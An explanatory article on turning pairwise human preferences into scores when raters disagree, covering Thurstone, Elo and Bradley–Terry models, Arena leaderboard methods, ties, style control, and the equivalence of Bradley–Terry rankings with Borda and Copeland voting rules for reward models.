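# Aggregating pairwise human preferences when raters disagree

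## What is being aggregated when people compare outputs in pairs?

Pairwise comparison is a way of measuring preferences by asking people to judge two things at a time. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to place items on a scale from such judgments, and in 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a model for rating chess players who had not all played one another. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at an equivalent model in 1952, now called the Bradley-Terry model.

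Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use pairwise comparisons because much of what they want from a system, such as a helpful answer or a good poem, can't be checked against a correct answer. They show people two outputs, ask which is better, and turn many such judgments into one score per output or per system. Some of these scores feed public leaderboards. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), a website where members of the public compare chatbots, ranked 427 systems from 9,241,799 votes. The company runs similar leaderboards for images and video. Developers also use comparisons to train reward models, which predict how much people will like an output. They then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). Survey researchers also use pairwise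 comparisons to rank ideas or images, showing respondents two at a time and asking them to pick one.

In all of these settings, raters may disagree. Any method that returns a single score has to resolve the disagreement, and the choice of method matters most for an output that some raters love and others dislike.

### A single vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a contest between two models from the website of the same name, now called Arena. A user had pasted in a multiple-choice biology question asking for the name of a plant's change between its haploid form (one set of chromosomes) and its diploid form (two sets). GPT-4-Turbo replied with only the words of the correct option, "an alternation of generations". Llama-2-13B-chat picked the same option, then explained the two forms and why the other options were wrong. A student with forty questions to get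 through might prefer the first reply, while one who had never understood the topic might prefer the second. Chiang and colleagues use the pair as an example where either choice is defensible.

The person who votes is the rater, each reply is an output, and GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B-chat are the systems that produced the replies. The procedure has changed little since 2024. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), a user types a prompt, reads two anonymous replies, and learns which systems wrote them only after voting. The 2024 version also let an undecided user continue the conversation or choose "tie" or "both are bad".

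### Why evaluators ask for comparisons instead of grades

If raters score each output out of ten, one rater's seven may be another's nine. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons instead because they thought a large, changing crowd was unlikely to apply one marking scheme consistently.

Limited evidence supports this worry. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), only eight participants scored how well captions matched images. They used the scale in noticeably different ways, but their average score followed the reference ratings closely, so averaging seems to have removed much of the problem. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier psychometric study of writing assessment, in which both human and AI raters were more reliable when they compared essays than when they marked them against fixed criteria. Halpern and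 colleagues argue that people recognise acceptable behaviour more easily than they can spell out in advance what makes it acceptable.

Pairwise comparisons remove differences in how raters use a scale, but not differences of opinion. Suppose two raters both prefer the longer biology answer, and one grades the pair 9 and 8 while the other grades it 5 and 4. Their grades are far apart, but their votes agree. A third rater who prefers the short answer would still disagree with them after the switch from grades to votes.

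The price is that a comparison carries no information about absolute quality. Two poor answers still produce a winner. The "both are bad" button recovers a little of this, but a table of wins and losses has no column for it. (A common convention counts any tie as half a win for each side.)

### From votes to a table of win rates

The simplest summary of raters' votes on many pairs is a table of win rates. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one output to another. For example, 100 raters might compare three answers to the biology question: the option alone, the option with a one-line reason, and the option with a full explanation.

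| Answer | Win rate over bare option | Win rate over one-line reason | Win rate over full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare option | – | 36% | 52% |
| One-line reason | 64% | – | 58% |
| Full explanation | 48% | 42% | – |

The first row means that 36 of the 100 raters prefer the bare option to the one-line reason, and 52 prefer it to the full explanation. The two cells for any pair add up to 100%. Halpern and colleagues write the quantity in each cell as

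P_x(y ≻ y′),

the probability that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers output y to output y′ on prompt x. Most of the methods in their survey take these probabilities as their only input.

Real tables are larger and less complete. One cell might record the result for GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B-chat; in a sample of 160 such contests drawn by Chiang and colleagues, Arena's users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2%. The 427 systems on the November 2026 leaderboard form 90,951 pairs, so nine million votes average about 100 per pair, but they are spread unevenly. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out a policy of showing new and leading systems more often and retiring old ones, and a system that left before another arrived cannot have met it. Arena lists a system only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and it reweights the votes so that how often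 it shows a pair does not shift the scores. The weighting matters because any average across a row depends on the field, meaning the set of opponents and how often the output meets each. Turning an incomplete table into one number per row requires a formula such as Elo or Bradley–Terry.

Counting preferences in a table discards much of the information before any formula is applied. Each cell gives the number of raters who preferred one output to another, but not who they were or how much they cared. On a leaderboard, it also omits the prompt.

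### Contested and middling outputs

Strength of preference is the easiest of these losses to see. Suppose 100 raters grade two outputs from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). Each block represents five raters.

| Grade | Contested output | Middling output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | █████████ 45 | 0 |
| 4 | █ 5 | ██ 10 |
| 3 | 0 | ████████████████ 80 |
| 2 | █ 5 | ██ 10 |
| 1 | █████████ 45 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |

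The output on the left is contested, with some raters placing it near the top and others near the bottom. The output on the right is middling, with nearly all raters placing it near the middle. Both have a mean grade of exactly 3, so an evaluator can easily tell them apart from the full set of grades but not from the averages alone.

Unlike grades, pairwise votes don't show how strongly raters prefer one output to another. A rater who finds an output offensive and a rater who finds it slightly dull each cast one vote against it. Suppose the contested output is compared with one that every rater gives a 3. The 50 raters who gave the contested output a 4 or a 5 vote for it and the other 50 vote against it, so its win rate is 50%. If the 45 raters who gave it a 1 raised their grade to 2, its mean would rise from 3.0 to 3.45, but they would still prefer the other output and the win rate would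 stay at 50%.

### What goes missing with the rater's identity

Discarding which rater cast each vote can lose more important information than discarding how strong the preferences were. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six systems, a to f, and two hypothetical populations of users. In the first population, 60% of users rank the systems a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second population contains ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. Both populations produce the same win-rate table, in which the alphabetically earlier system in any pair wins 60% of the votes.

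The position of system f shows how much the shared table leaves open.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Users who rank f first | 40% | 0% |
| Users who rank f fourth | 0% | 100% |
| Users who rank f last | 60% | 0% |
| Win rate of f against each rival | 40% | 40% |

In the first population, f is about as contested as a system can be, while in the second, every user ranks it fourth of six. Both populations produce the same table, so nobody could tell from the table alone which one had voted, and any score computed from it would be the same for both.

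The difference matters in practice if, for example, users try the three top-ranked systems, a, b and c, and keep the one they like best. In the second population this works for everyone, because each user's favourite is among the three. In the first population, 40% of users would be trying the three systems they like least.

The table shows 40% for f against both a and b, but not whether the same people prefer f in both comparisons. In the first population, everyone who prefers f to a also prefers f to b, while in the second, nobody who prefers f to a also prefers f to b. A record of who cast each vote would distinguish the two populations, provided that each rater judged more than one pair.

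### Scoring outputs and scoring systems

So far the raters have mostly judged outputs to a single prompt. A leaderboard scores systems, and a system answers many different prompts, so its win rate is an average over prompts as well as over raters. For two systems S and T,

W(S, T) = Σ q(z) · P_z(S ≻ T),

where q(z) is the share of comparisons that use prompt z, and P_z(S ≻ T) is the share of raters who prefer S's output on that prompt.

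A system can therefore reach a 50% win rate in two different ways. Suppose half of the prompts on a leaderboard ask for code and half for poems.

| Situation | S's win rate on code | S's win rate on poems | S's win rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters split evenly on every prompt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Raters agree on every prompt | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In the second row, no two raters disagree about an output. S writes better code and T writes better poems, so a service that sent each request to the right system would satisfy everybody. Sending requests by type wouldn't help in the first row, because the raters disagree with each other and the service would have to know who was asking. If code rises to 80% of the prompts, S's overall win rate rises to 80% in the second row but stays at 50% in the first.

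Differences between prompts are large in practice. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the contests on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. The judge was another AI system, GPT-4-Turbo, so these figures don't measure disagreement among people. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that Arena rankings, which are based on human votes, also vary substantially between categories of prompt. The rankings diverged sharply in mathematics and data processing and were unstable on politically contested prompts.

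An overall score weights each kind of prompt by how often users submit it. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that questions about the database language SQL made up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so they had almost no influence on the ranking. A stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and they estimate that Arena would have to collect about a million votes overall to get that many. They trained a language model to read a prompt and predict how each system would score on it. On 41,507 held-out votes, the improvement of these predictions over the overall leaderboard was several times as large as the leaderboard's improvement over a coin toss. When Frick and colleagues used the predictions to send each prompt to a suitable system, the combination took first place on Arena in January 2025, 25 points above the previous leader.

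So a good part of what looks like an even match in the overall figures comes from differences between prompts, though it is hard to establish how much from this kind of data. On Arena, the person who writes the prompt also casts the vote, so a contest normally has one judge, and the votes don't show whether a second rater would have agreed. A prompt's wording may also reveal something about its writer, so a model that predicts votes from prompts could be picking up differences between people as well as between tasks.

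### Where disagreement comes from

Two raters who see the same pair may vote differently for several reasons. One may have made a mistake, such as pressing the wrong button or missing a factual error halfway down a long answer. The task may be unclear, as with the biology prompt, which doesn't indicate whether the user wanted an answer to copy down or a lesson. Raters also differ in taste, and some like short replies. They differ in values too, as when a prompt concerns abortion or immigration and the two outputs lean in different directions.

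We need evidence to determine how common each of these is and whether anyone can tell them apart. The standard way of training a reward model in effect assumes an answer. As Halpern and colleagues point out, it treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting votes as noisy readings of one shared standard. That assumption is reasonable for slips but much harder to defend when a vote depends on values, since both raters may have read carefully and reported exactly what they think.

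## How do Elo and Bradley–Terry turn judgments into scores?

Elo and Bradley–Terry both give each output or system a single score, and both assume that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one item to the other. Elo updates the scores of the two items compared after each vote, while Bradley–Terry fits all the scores to all the votes at once.

### Updating after each vote

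Arpad Elo devised his system for chess, and the United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960. If outputs A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The 400 is a convention. It means that a 400-point lead corresponds to 10-to-1 odds, or a win rate of 91%. After a vote, A's rating becomes

R_A + K · (S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far a single vote can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

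Suppose A has a rating of 1100, B has a rating of 1000, and K is 32. The formula gives A an expected win rate of 64%. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points. If A loses, it drops 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points. If A wins 64 of 100 votes, it gains about 737 points from the wins and drops about 737 from the 36 losses, so the 100-point gap is stable on average.

This calculation does not depend on who casts each vote. The stable gap is 100 points whether 64 of 100 raters always prefer A and the other 36 always prefer B, or all 100 raters find the two nearly equal and each picks A 64% of the time.

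### Votes that arrive in blocks

Elo processes votes one at a time, so the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. In the previous section's example, 50 raters preferred the contested output, and the other 50 preferred an output that everyone graded 3. Both outputs start at 1000, and K is again 32.

| Order of the 100 votes | Contested output after 50 votes | Contested output after 100 votes |
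|---|---|---|
| All 50 supporters, then all 50 opponents | 1246 | 774 |
| All 50 opponents, then all 50 supporters | 754 | 1226 |
| Supporters and opponents alternate | 992 | 992 |

The votes split 50–50 in every row, yet the final ratings differ by as much as 452 points. In the first row, ten votes against the output erase the lead it gained from 50 votes in its favour, because a heavy favourite loses almost the full 32 points when it is defeated. The other 40 votes against it then lower its rating to 774. When two ratings are close, each new vote shrinks the existing gap by about 9%, so the effect of an old vote halves after roughly seven more votes.

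Any evenly matched pair of outputs can get a run of votes for one side, but long runs are more likely when different groups of raters prefer different outputs. A long run can then occur just because one group votes before the other, for instance because they live in different time zones. If raters simply can't tell the outputs apart, their votes resemble coin tosses.

A smaller K reduces the swing. With K at 4, the sequence in the first row peaks at 1077 and ends at 967. However, a new output then takes longer to reach its proper rating. Evaluators can also shuffle the votes many times and average the results. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study of language models by Boubdir and colleagues, which found that the order of the matches and the number of shuffles could change Elo rankings drastically.

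Giving recent results more weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) describes this weighting as both the benefit and the drawback of online scores, which change with each vote, because they adapt to new conditions but never settle. When raters judge a fixed output, there is little reason to give the latest rater more weight than the first.

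### Fitting all the votes at once

Bradley–Terry gives output i a score θ_i and sets the probability that a rater prefers i to j at

p_ij = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)).

In Bradley–Terry, the difference between the scores of items i and j is the log-odds that i beats j, ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)). Elo uses the same curve in different units. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 Elo points.

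| Win rate | Difference in log-odds | Difference in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 64% | 0.58 | 100 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |

To fit the scores, an evaluator looks for the values that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If w_ij is the number of times raters preferred i to j, the likelihood of the whole record is

L(θ) = ∏_{i<j} p_ij^(w_ij) · (1 − p_ij)^(w_ji).

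The order of the votes does not affect this product. The contested output with 50 votes for and 50 against gets the same score as its rival, whichever group voted first.

Calculus shows what the best scores have in common. At the maximum of L, every output satisfies

Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij · p_ij,

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. In words, the number of wins that the model predicts for each output equals the number it actually had.

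In the biology question, each pair of answers received 100 votes. The one-line reason won 122 of its 200 votes, the full explanation 90 and the bare option 88. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model and setting the average score to 1000 gives them 1052, 976 and 972 Elo points respectively.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| One-line reason over bare option | 64% | 61.3% |
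| One-line reason over full explanation | 58% | 60.7% |
| Full explanation over bare option | 48% | 50.7% |

The fitted scores reproduce each option's total wins but not the individual win rates, because three scores have only two independent differences, which is too few to reproduce three win rates. The full explanation scores slightly higher than the bare option even though 52 of the 100 raters preferred the bare option. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking always follows total wins, as it does under an older voting rule called the Borda score.

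In practice, evaluators fit the model with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang arrange the votes in a table with one row per vote and one column per system. Each row has a 1 in the column of the system shown on the left, a −1 in the column of the system shown on the right, and zeros elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand system won. The coefficient that the regression finds for each column is that system's Bradley–Terry score. Elo is a closely related method that takes one small step towards a better fit after each vote, and K sets the size of the step.

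Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions, so evaluators have to fix a reference point, such as an average of 1000. An output that wins every comparison has no finite best score, because a higher score would always fit better. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for a penalty on large scores to keep the scores finite. They also describe converting scores to chess-style ratings by multiplying by 400 and adding 1000. This is correct for scores in base-10 logarithms, but scores in natural logarithms need a multiplier of 173.7.

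### Thurstone's model and its separate spreads

Thurstone's 1927 model is the common ancestor of both methods, and it contained something that they leave out. Thurstone supposed that an item's appeal varies from one judgment to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The rater picks whichever item has more appeal at that moment. If the variation follows a normal distribution,

P(i ≻ j) = Φ( (μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2σ_ij) ),

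where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and σ_ij measures how far the appeal of the two items rises and falls together.

Thurstone allowed the variation to come from one person judging repeatedly or from many people judging once each. With many people, σ_i reflects how much they disagree about item i. The contested and middling outputs in the previous section both had a mean grade of 3, but their standard deviations were 1.92 and 0.45, respectively. Thurstone's full model can represent this difference by giving the contested output a larger σ_i.

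Thurstone's full model also has many quantities to estimate, so he proposed a series of simplifications. Case V, the simplest and most widely used, assumes that every item has the same spread and that the items' appeals vary independently. The denominator is then the same for every pair, so only the averages matter. Bradley–Terry also assumes equal spreads, but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Both models therefore assume the same spread for a contested output as for a middling one, which can raise or lower the contested output's score depending on the other outputs in the comparison.

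Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues put the separate spreads back in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). They fitted 30 versions of these models to 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 systems. The top of the ranking stayed stable in the versions they compared, but lower positions moved more. Including or omitting separate spreads and correlations affected the ranking more than the method of handling ties.

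These spreads don't measure how much raters disagree about each system. Ameli and colleagues point out that different combinations of spreads and correlations lead to identical predictions, so the votes aren't enough to determine each system's spread. On a leaderboard, the spreads would also mix differences between people with differences between prompts.

### Ties and "both are bad"

Ties made up 20.4% of the votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed, so how ties are counted matters. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for each output. The win rate is then 50% whether 100 raters all call two outputs equal or 50 strongly prefer one and 50 strongly prefer the other.

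Counting each tie as half a win also brings scores closer together than discarding ties does. If a system has 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties against a rival, counting half-wins gives it a win rate of 70% and a lead of 147 Elo points. Discarding the ties gives it a win rate of 75% and a lead of 191 points.

Statisticians have proposed models in which a tie is a separate outcome. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold below which a rater cannot notice the difference in appeal and declares a tie. With a threshold of 70 Elo points, two equally strong systems would tie in a fifth of their contests. Roger Davidson's 1970 model uses a different formula but also makes ties most common between evenly matched systems. When Ameli and colleagues applied these models to Arena's votes, the models' predictions of ties were off by more than 10%. Allowing the threshold to vary from pair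 to pair cut the error by a factor of about 100.

This suggests that ties depend on more than how close two systems are in strength, and the prompt seems to be one other factor. If two systems both name the capital of France correctly, a tie may mean only that the question was easy. Elo still treats the tie as evidence that the systems are equally strong, so a system rated 1100 loses about 4.5 points when it ties with one rated 1000.

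In 2025, researchers tested whether ratings should change after draws, using three arena datasets and four rating systems. Leaving ratings unchanged after a draw improved predictions of later results, including draws, in all four systems, though only by 1–3% in relative terms. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on very easy prompts as on others, and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones.

A vote of "both are bad" is harder to score. Counting it as an ordinary tie gives two terrible replies the same result as two excellent ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of Arena votes, codes a tie as 0.5 but "both are bad" as 0, the same value as a defeat. Giving both systems a 0 records that the rater disliked both replies, but Bradley–Terry requires the two results to add up to 1.

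### What the margin of error measures

Leaderboards usually print a confidence interval beside each score, and it would be easy to take a wide interval as a sign that raters disagree. In fact it shows how precisely the votes determine the score. If raters compare two outputs n times and prefer one of them at a rate p, the standard error of the gap in Elo points is about

173.7 / √(n · p · (1 − p)).

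| Result of 1,000 votes | Gap in Elo points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | ±22 |
| 90–10 | 382 | ±36 |
| 99–1 | 798 | ±108 |

The margin is narrowest when raters are evenly split, because a few votes either way change the odds a lot when one side has nearly all the votes. More votes narrow the margin in every row. With 100,000 votes, an even split would have a margin of about ±2 points, even though the raters would be just as divided.

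The same is true of rating systems that measure uncertainty. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman introduced in 1995, adds a "rating deviation" to each Elo-style rating. Daynauth and colleagues explain that this deviation falls as a player plays more games, regardless of the results. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games, also tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of each player's skill. In both systems, the uncertainty comes from a lack of data. With thousands of votes each, a contested output and a middling one would both have small deviations.

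Arena gives each system a raw rank, based on its score alone, and a rank spread, based on confidence intervals. The best rank in a system's spread is one more than the number of systems whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst rank is one more than the number of other systems whose upper bounds are above its lower bound.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the company's open-source scoring software, includes an example of how wide these spreads can be. It lists the top ten systems from a set of votes released in July 2025. Grok 4 came third with a score of 1093 and an interval from 1078 to 1108. Only one system's interval lay entirely above 1108, and seven systems, including that one, had intervals that reached above 1078. Grok 4's rank spread among the ten systems therefore ran from 2nd to 8th.

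### How the algorithms compare on real votes

Daynauth and colleagues tested Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method on two sets of human votes. The Markov chain method simulates walkers that move between systems, usually towards the winner of a contest, and gives the highest rank to the system they visit most.

One set of votes, from Chatbot Arena, covered 244,978 contests among 57 systems. The contests were spread very unevenly, with some systems in fewer than 1,000 and others in more than 30,000. The other set, SLAM, had 11 systems, each in 501 to 529 contests.

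The researchers looked for cases where most raters preferred one system to a second and the second to a third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. They also fitted each method to 75% of the votes, used it to predict the rest, and measured the predictions with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
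|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley–Terry was best at keeping the order, but Elo and Glicko predicted the Arena votes better. Daynauth and colleagues think Bradley–Terry overestimated dominant systems. For GPT-4-Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 defeats, Bradley–Terry's F1 score was 0.82, against at least 0.92 for the other methods. On SLAM, where every system had a similar number of contests, the four methods predicted about equally well.

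Elo did well on Arena, but its accuracy varied more with the settings than Glicko's or the Markov chain method's, especially on the smaller dataset. It worked best with K below the customary 32.

University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), an article about the study, presents Glicko as the most consistent method when the numbers of comparisons are uneven and warns that Bradley–Terry could make a new system look stronger than it is. But Glicko didn't lead either test on the Arena votes, so the argument for it depends on how much an evaluator values consistency over the best result in any one test.

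These tests measure how well a ranking reflects majority preferences and predicts votes. A method could do well on both without showing when raters were divided over an output.

### How Arena computes its scores now

Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, but in January 2026, when the company was still called LMArena, the site's FAQ still said that votes updated an Elo rating. Arena's *FAQ* now names Bradley–Terry and says that only votes cast before the systems' names appear count towards the rankings.

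Arena removes some votes before calculating scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it limits how often very common prompts can appear. When it tightened this limit in July 2025, it filtered out around 10% of votes. It also drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which system is replying. Since September 2025, it has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Arena wants to exclude people who vote arbitrarily, but this filter could also exclude people with unusual tastes.

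Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry regression to the remaining votes, giving less weight to each vote from a frequently shown pair. This reweighting widens the confidence intervals. Arena used to estimate the intervals by resampling the votes many times and refitting the model each time. In July 2025 it replaced this method with a formula that gave nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

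Arena had been turning 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into contests between two randomly chosen systems, and in May 2026 it began counting the votes from these contests. Voters in them favoured the reply on the left and systems from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias to reduce its effect on the scores.

Arena also removed a rare source of information about disagreement in March 2026, when it limited voting on each pair of videos in its video leaderboards to the person who wrote the prompt. Before then, several people could vote on the same pair because the contests took place on a public Discord server.

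### Style control

Arena also adjusts some of its scores for the style of the replies. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced this adjustment in August 2024, after users asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Li and colleagues added measures of style to the regression, so that for length alone the model becomes

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γ · z)),

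where z is the difference in length between the two replies divided by their combined length, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. Dividing by the combined length means that an extra 20 tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more when the replies have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The full version also measures headings, bold text and lists.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. When the model included all four, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading systems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also uses Bradley–Terry with adjustments for length and formatting, as well as for how long replies take to load.

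Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may remove some real quality along with style. A reply that includes detailed reasoning may be both longer and more accurate, and the regression can't fully separate the effect of length from that of accuracy. The effect of style also varies between tasks. In August 2025, Arena made ordinary Bradley–Terry the default for its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes there differently.

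Raters can also differ in how they respond to style, but the regression estimates one value of γ for all of them. Suppose two systems are otherwise equal, and half of the raters choose the longer reply 73% of the time while the other half choose it 27%. The longer reply wins 50% of the votes overall, so the estimate of γ would be about zero, as it would be if nobody cared about length.

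## What voting rule does a Bradley–Terry score amount to?

When every pair of outputs has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks the outputs in the same order as the Borda score, which Jean-Charles de Borda promoted for elections in the 18th century. Under Borda's rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival the voter places lower. An output's Borda score is its average win rate against the other outputs, which equals its points divided by the most it could have earned.

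So anyone who fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes of people who disagree is in effect ranking the options by Borda count, whether or not they meant to choose a voting rule.

### Four outputs and 100 raters

Suppose 100 raters each vote on every pair of four outputs, L, M, A and R. Fifty-five raters rank them L > M > A > R, and the other 45 rank them R > M > A > L.

| Output | Win rate over L | Over M | Over A | Over R | Borda score |
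|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| M | 45% | – | 100% | 55% | 0.667 |
| A | 45% | 0% | – | 55% | 0.333 |
| R | 45% | 45% | 45% | – | 0.45 |

M has the highest Borda score, even though 55 of the 100 raters rank L first. Every rater ranks M second, so M earns two of the three possible points from each. L earns three points from each of the 55 raters and none from the other 45.

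Fitting Bradley–Terry to these votes, with the average set at 1000, gives M 1092 Elo points, L 1027, R 973 and A 908, which is the same order. The individual predictions are poor. The scores imply that M beats L 59.2% of the time, A 74.3% and R 66.5%, but the actual figures are 45%, 100% and 55%. Still, both sets add up to 200%. Here the middling output, M, ranks above the contested ones, L and R, but other votes could put such outputs in a different order.

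### Why the scores follow the wins

Let P_ij be the share of raters who prefer output i to output j, and p_ij the share that the fitted scores predict. If every pair has the same number of votes, the best scores maximise

ℓ(θ) = Σ_{i<j} [P_ij · ln p_ij + P_ji · ln p_ji].

The first step is to see what happens when θ_i rises slightly. In the Bradley–Terry formula, ln p_ij rises at the rate 1 − p_ij and ln p_ji falls at the rate p_ij. Since P_ij and P_ji add up to 1, the slope of ℓ is

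Σ_{j≠i} [P_ij · (1 − p_ij) − P_ji · p_ij] = Σ_{j≠i} (P_ij − p_ij).

At the maximum this slope is zero, which gives the equality between predicted and actual wins stated in the previous section.

It remains to show that an output with more predicted wins has a higher score. The difficulty is that two outputs don't face quite the same opponents, since M meets L but L doesn't meet itself. We can get around this by adding an imaginary contest between each output and itself, which counts as half a win. Define

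f(t) = Σ_j 1 / (1 + e^−(t − θ_j)),

where the sum covers all the outputs. This is the number of wins that the model predicts for an output with score t. For output i,

f(θ_i) = ½ + Σ_{j≠i} p_ij = ½ + Σ_{j≠i} P_ij.

Every term of f increases with t, and f is the same function for every output. One output therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins. Dividing the wins by the number of opponents gives the Borda score.

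The proof works for any table of win rates, including one produced by two opposed groups, so the votes need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also holds with the penalty that evaluators sometimes add to keep scores finite. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with a penalty of strength λ, the average win rate of an output with score θ_i equals λθ_i plus its average predicted win rate. Both terms rise with the score, so ranking outputs by score still gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

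### From chess tournaments to reward models

According to Halpern and colleagues, the equality between predicted and observed wins appears in Zermelo's 1929 paper. Bradley and Terry found it independently, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that the true win probabilities came from the model, so that each item has a real strength, which both its score and its total wins estimate. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda's rule in nearly its present form in 2009.

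Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) extended the result to reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not recorded with it, such as who the rater is. A rater with hidden context z gives output a the utility u(a, z) and votes for the output with the higher utility. The training data contain only the average of these votes over all values of z. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores learned from these data rank outputs by Borda score.

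Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The developer doesn't record income, so the reward model learns to give a low score to information about the grant. The majority gains a little, while students who need the grant may never hear of it.

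Borda's rule also gives raters a reason to vote dishonestly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models inherit this problem. In the example with four outputs, L's supporters could pretend to prefer A to M. If all 55 did so, M's Borda score would fall from 0.667 to 0.483 and L would come first with 0.55, though 36 would be enough. They would have to know how the other raters were likely to vote, which is easier on a public leaderboard than in a private labelling project.

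### Taking the majority's answer first

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's answer, treating the minority's votes as mistakes. This changes the voting rule. If each win rate above 50% becomes 100% and each one below 50% becomes 0%, an output's total wins equal the number of rivals it beats by majority vote. Halpern and colleagues identify this as Copeland's rule, which Arthur Copeland described in 1951.

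| Output | Majority contests won | Place under Copeland | Place under Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 3 | 1st | 2nd |
| M | 2 | 2nd | 1st |
| A | 1 | 3rd | 4th |
| R | 0 | 4th | 3rd |

L now comes first. The whole ranking matches that of the 55 raters, and the preferences of the other 45 have no effect on it. Because L wins every contest, its score is finite only if the developer adds a penalty.

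Copeland's rule treats a 55% majority the same as a unanimous one, which makes it sensitive to small shifts between evenly matched groups. If six raters moved from the larger group to the smaller, R would go from last place to first and L from first to last. Under Borda's rule, M would stay first at 0.667, while L and R would move to 0.49 and 0.51 respectively. A step that seems only to clean up the data can therefore determine which output wins.

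### Who finds a favourite near the top

A group of users whose favorite system isn't ranked first might still find one it likes in second or third place. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* tests for this with local stability, a condition from the theory of committee elections. The top k systems are locally stable if there is no system outside them that more than 1/k of users prefer to all k.

Bradley–Terry fails this test in the earlier example with six systems, a to f, when users split 60–40 between opposite rankings. The 40% who prefer f to all of the top three exceed the 33.3% limit for three places. Bradley–Terry passes for the population with ten different rankings, even though the scores are identical.

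The limit is fairly lenient. With the outputs L, M, A and R, Bradley–Terry's top two are M and L, although 45% of raters prefer R to both. That share is within the limit, which is 50% for two places.

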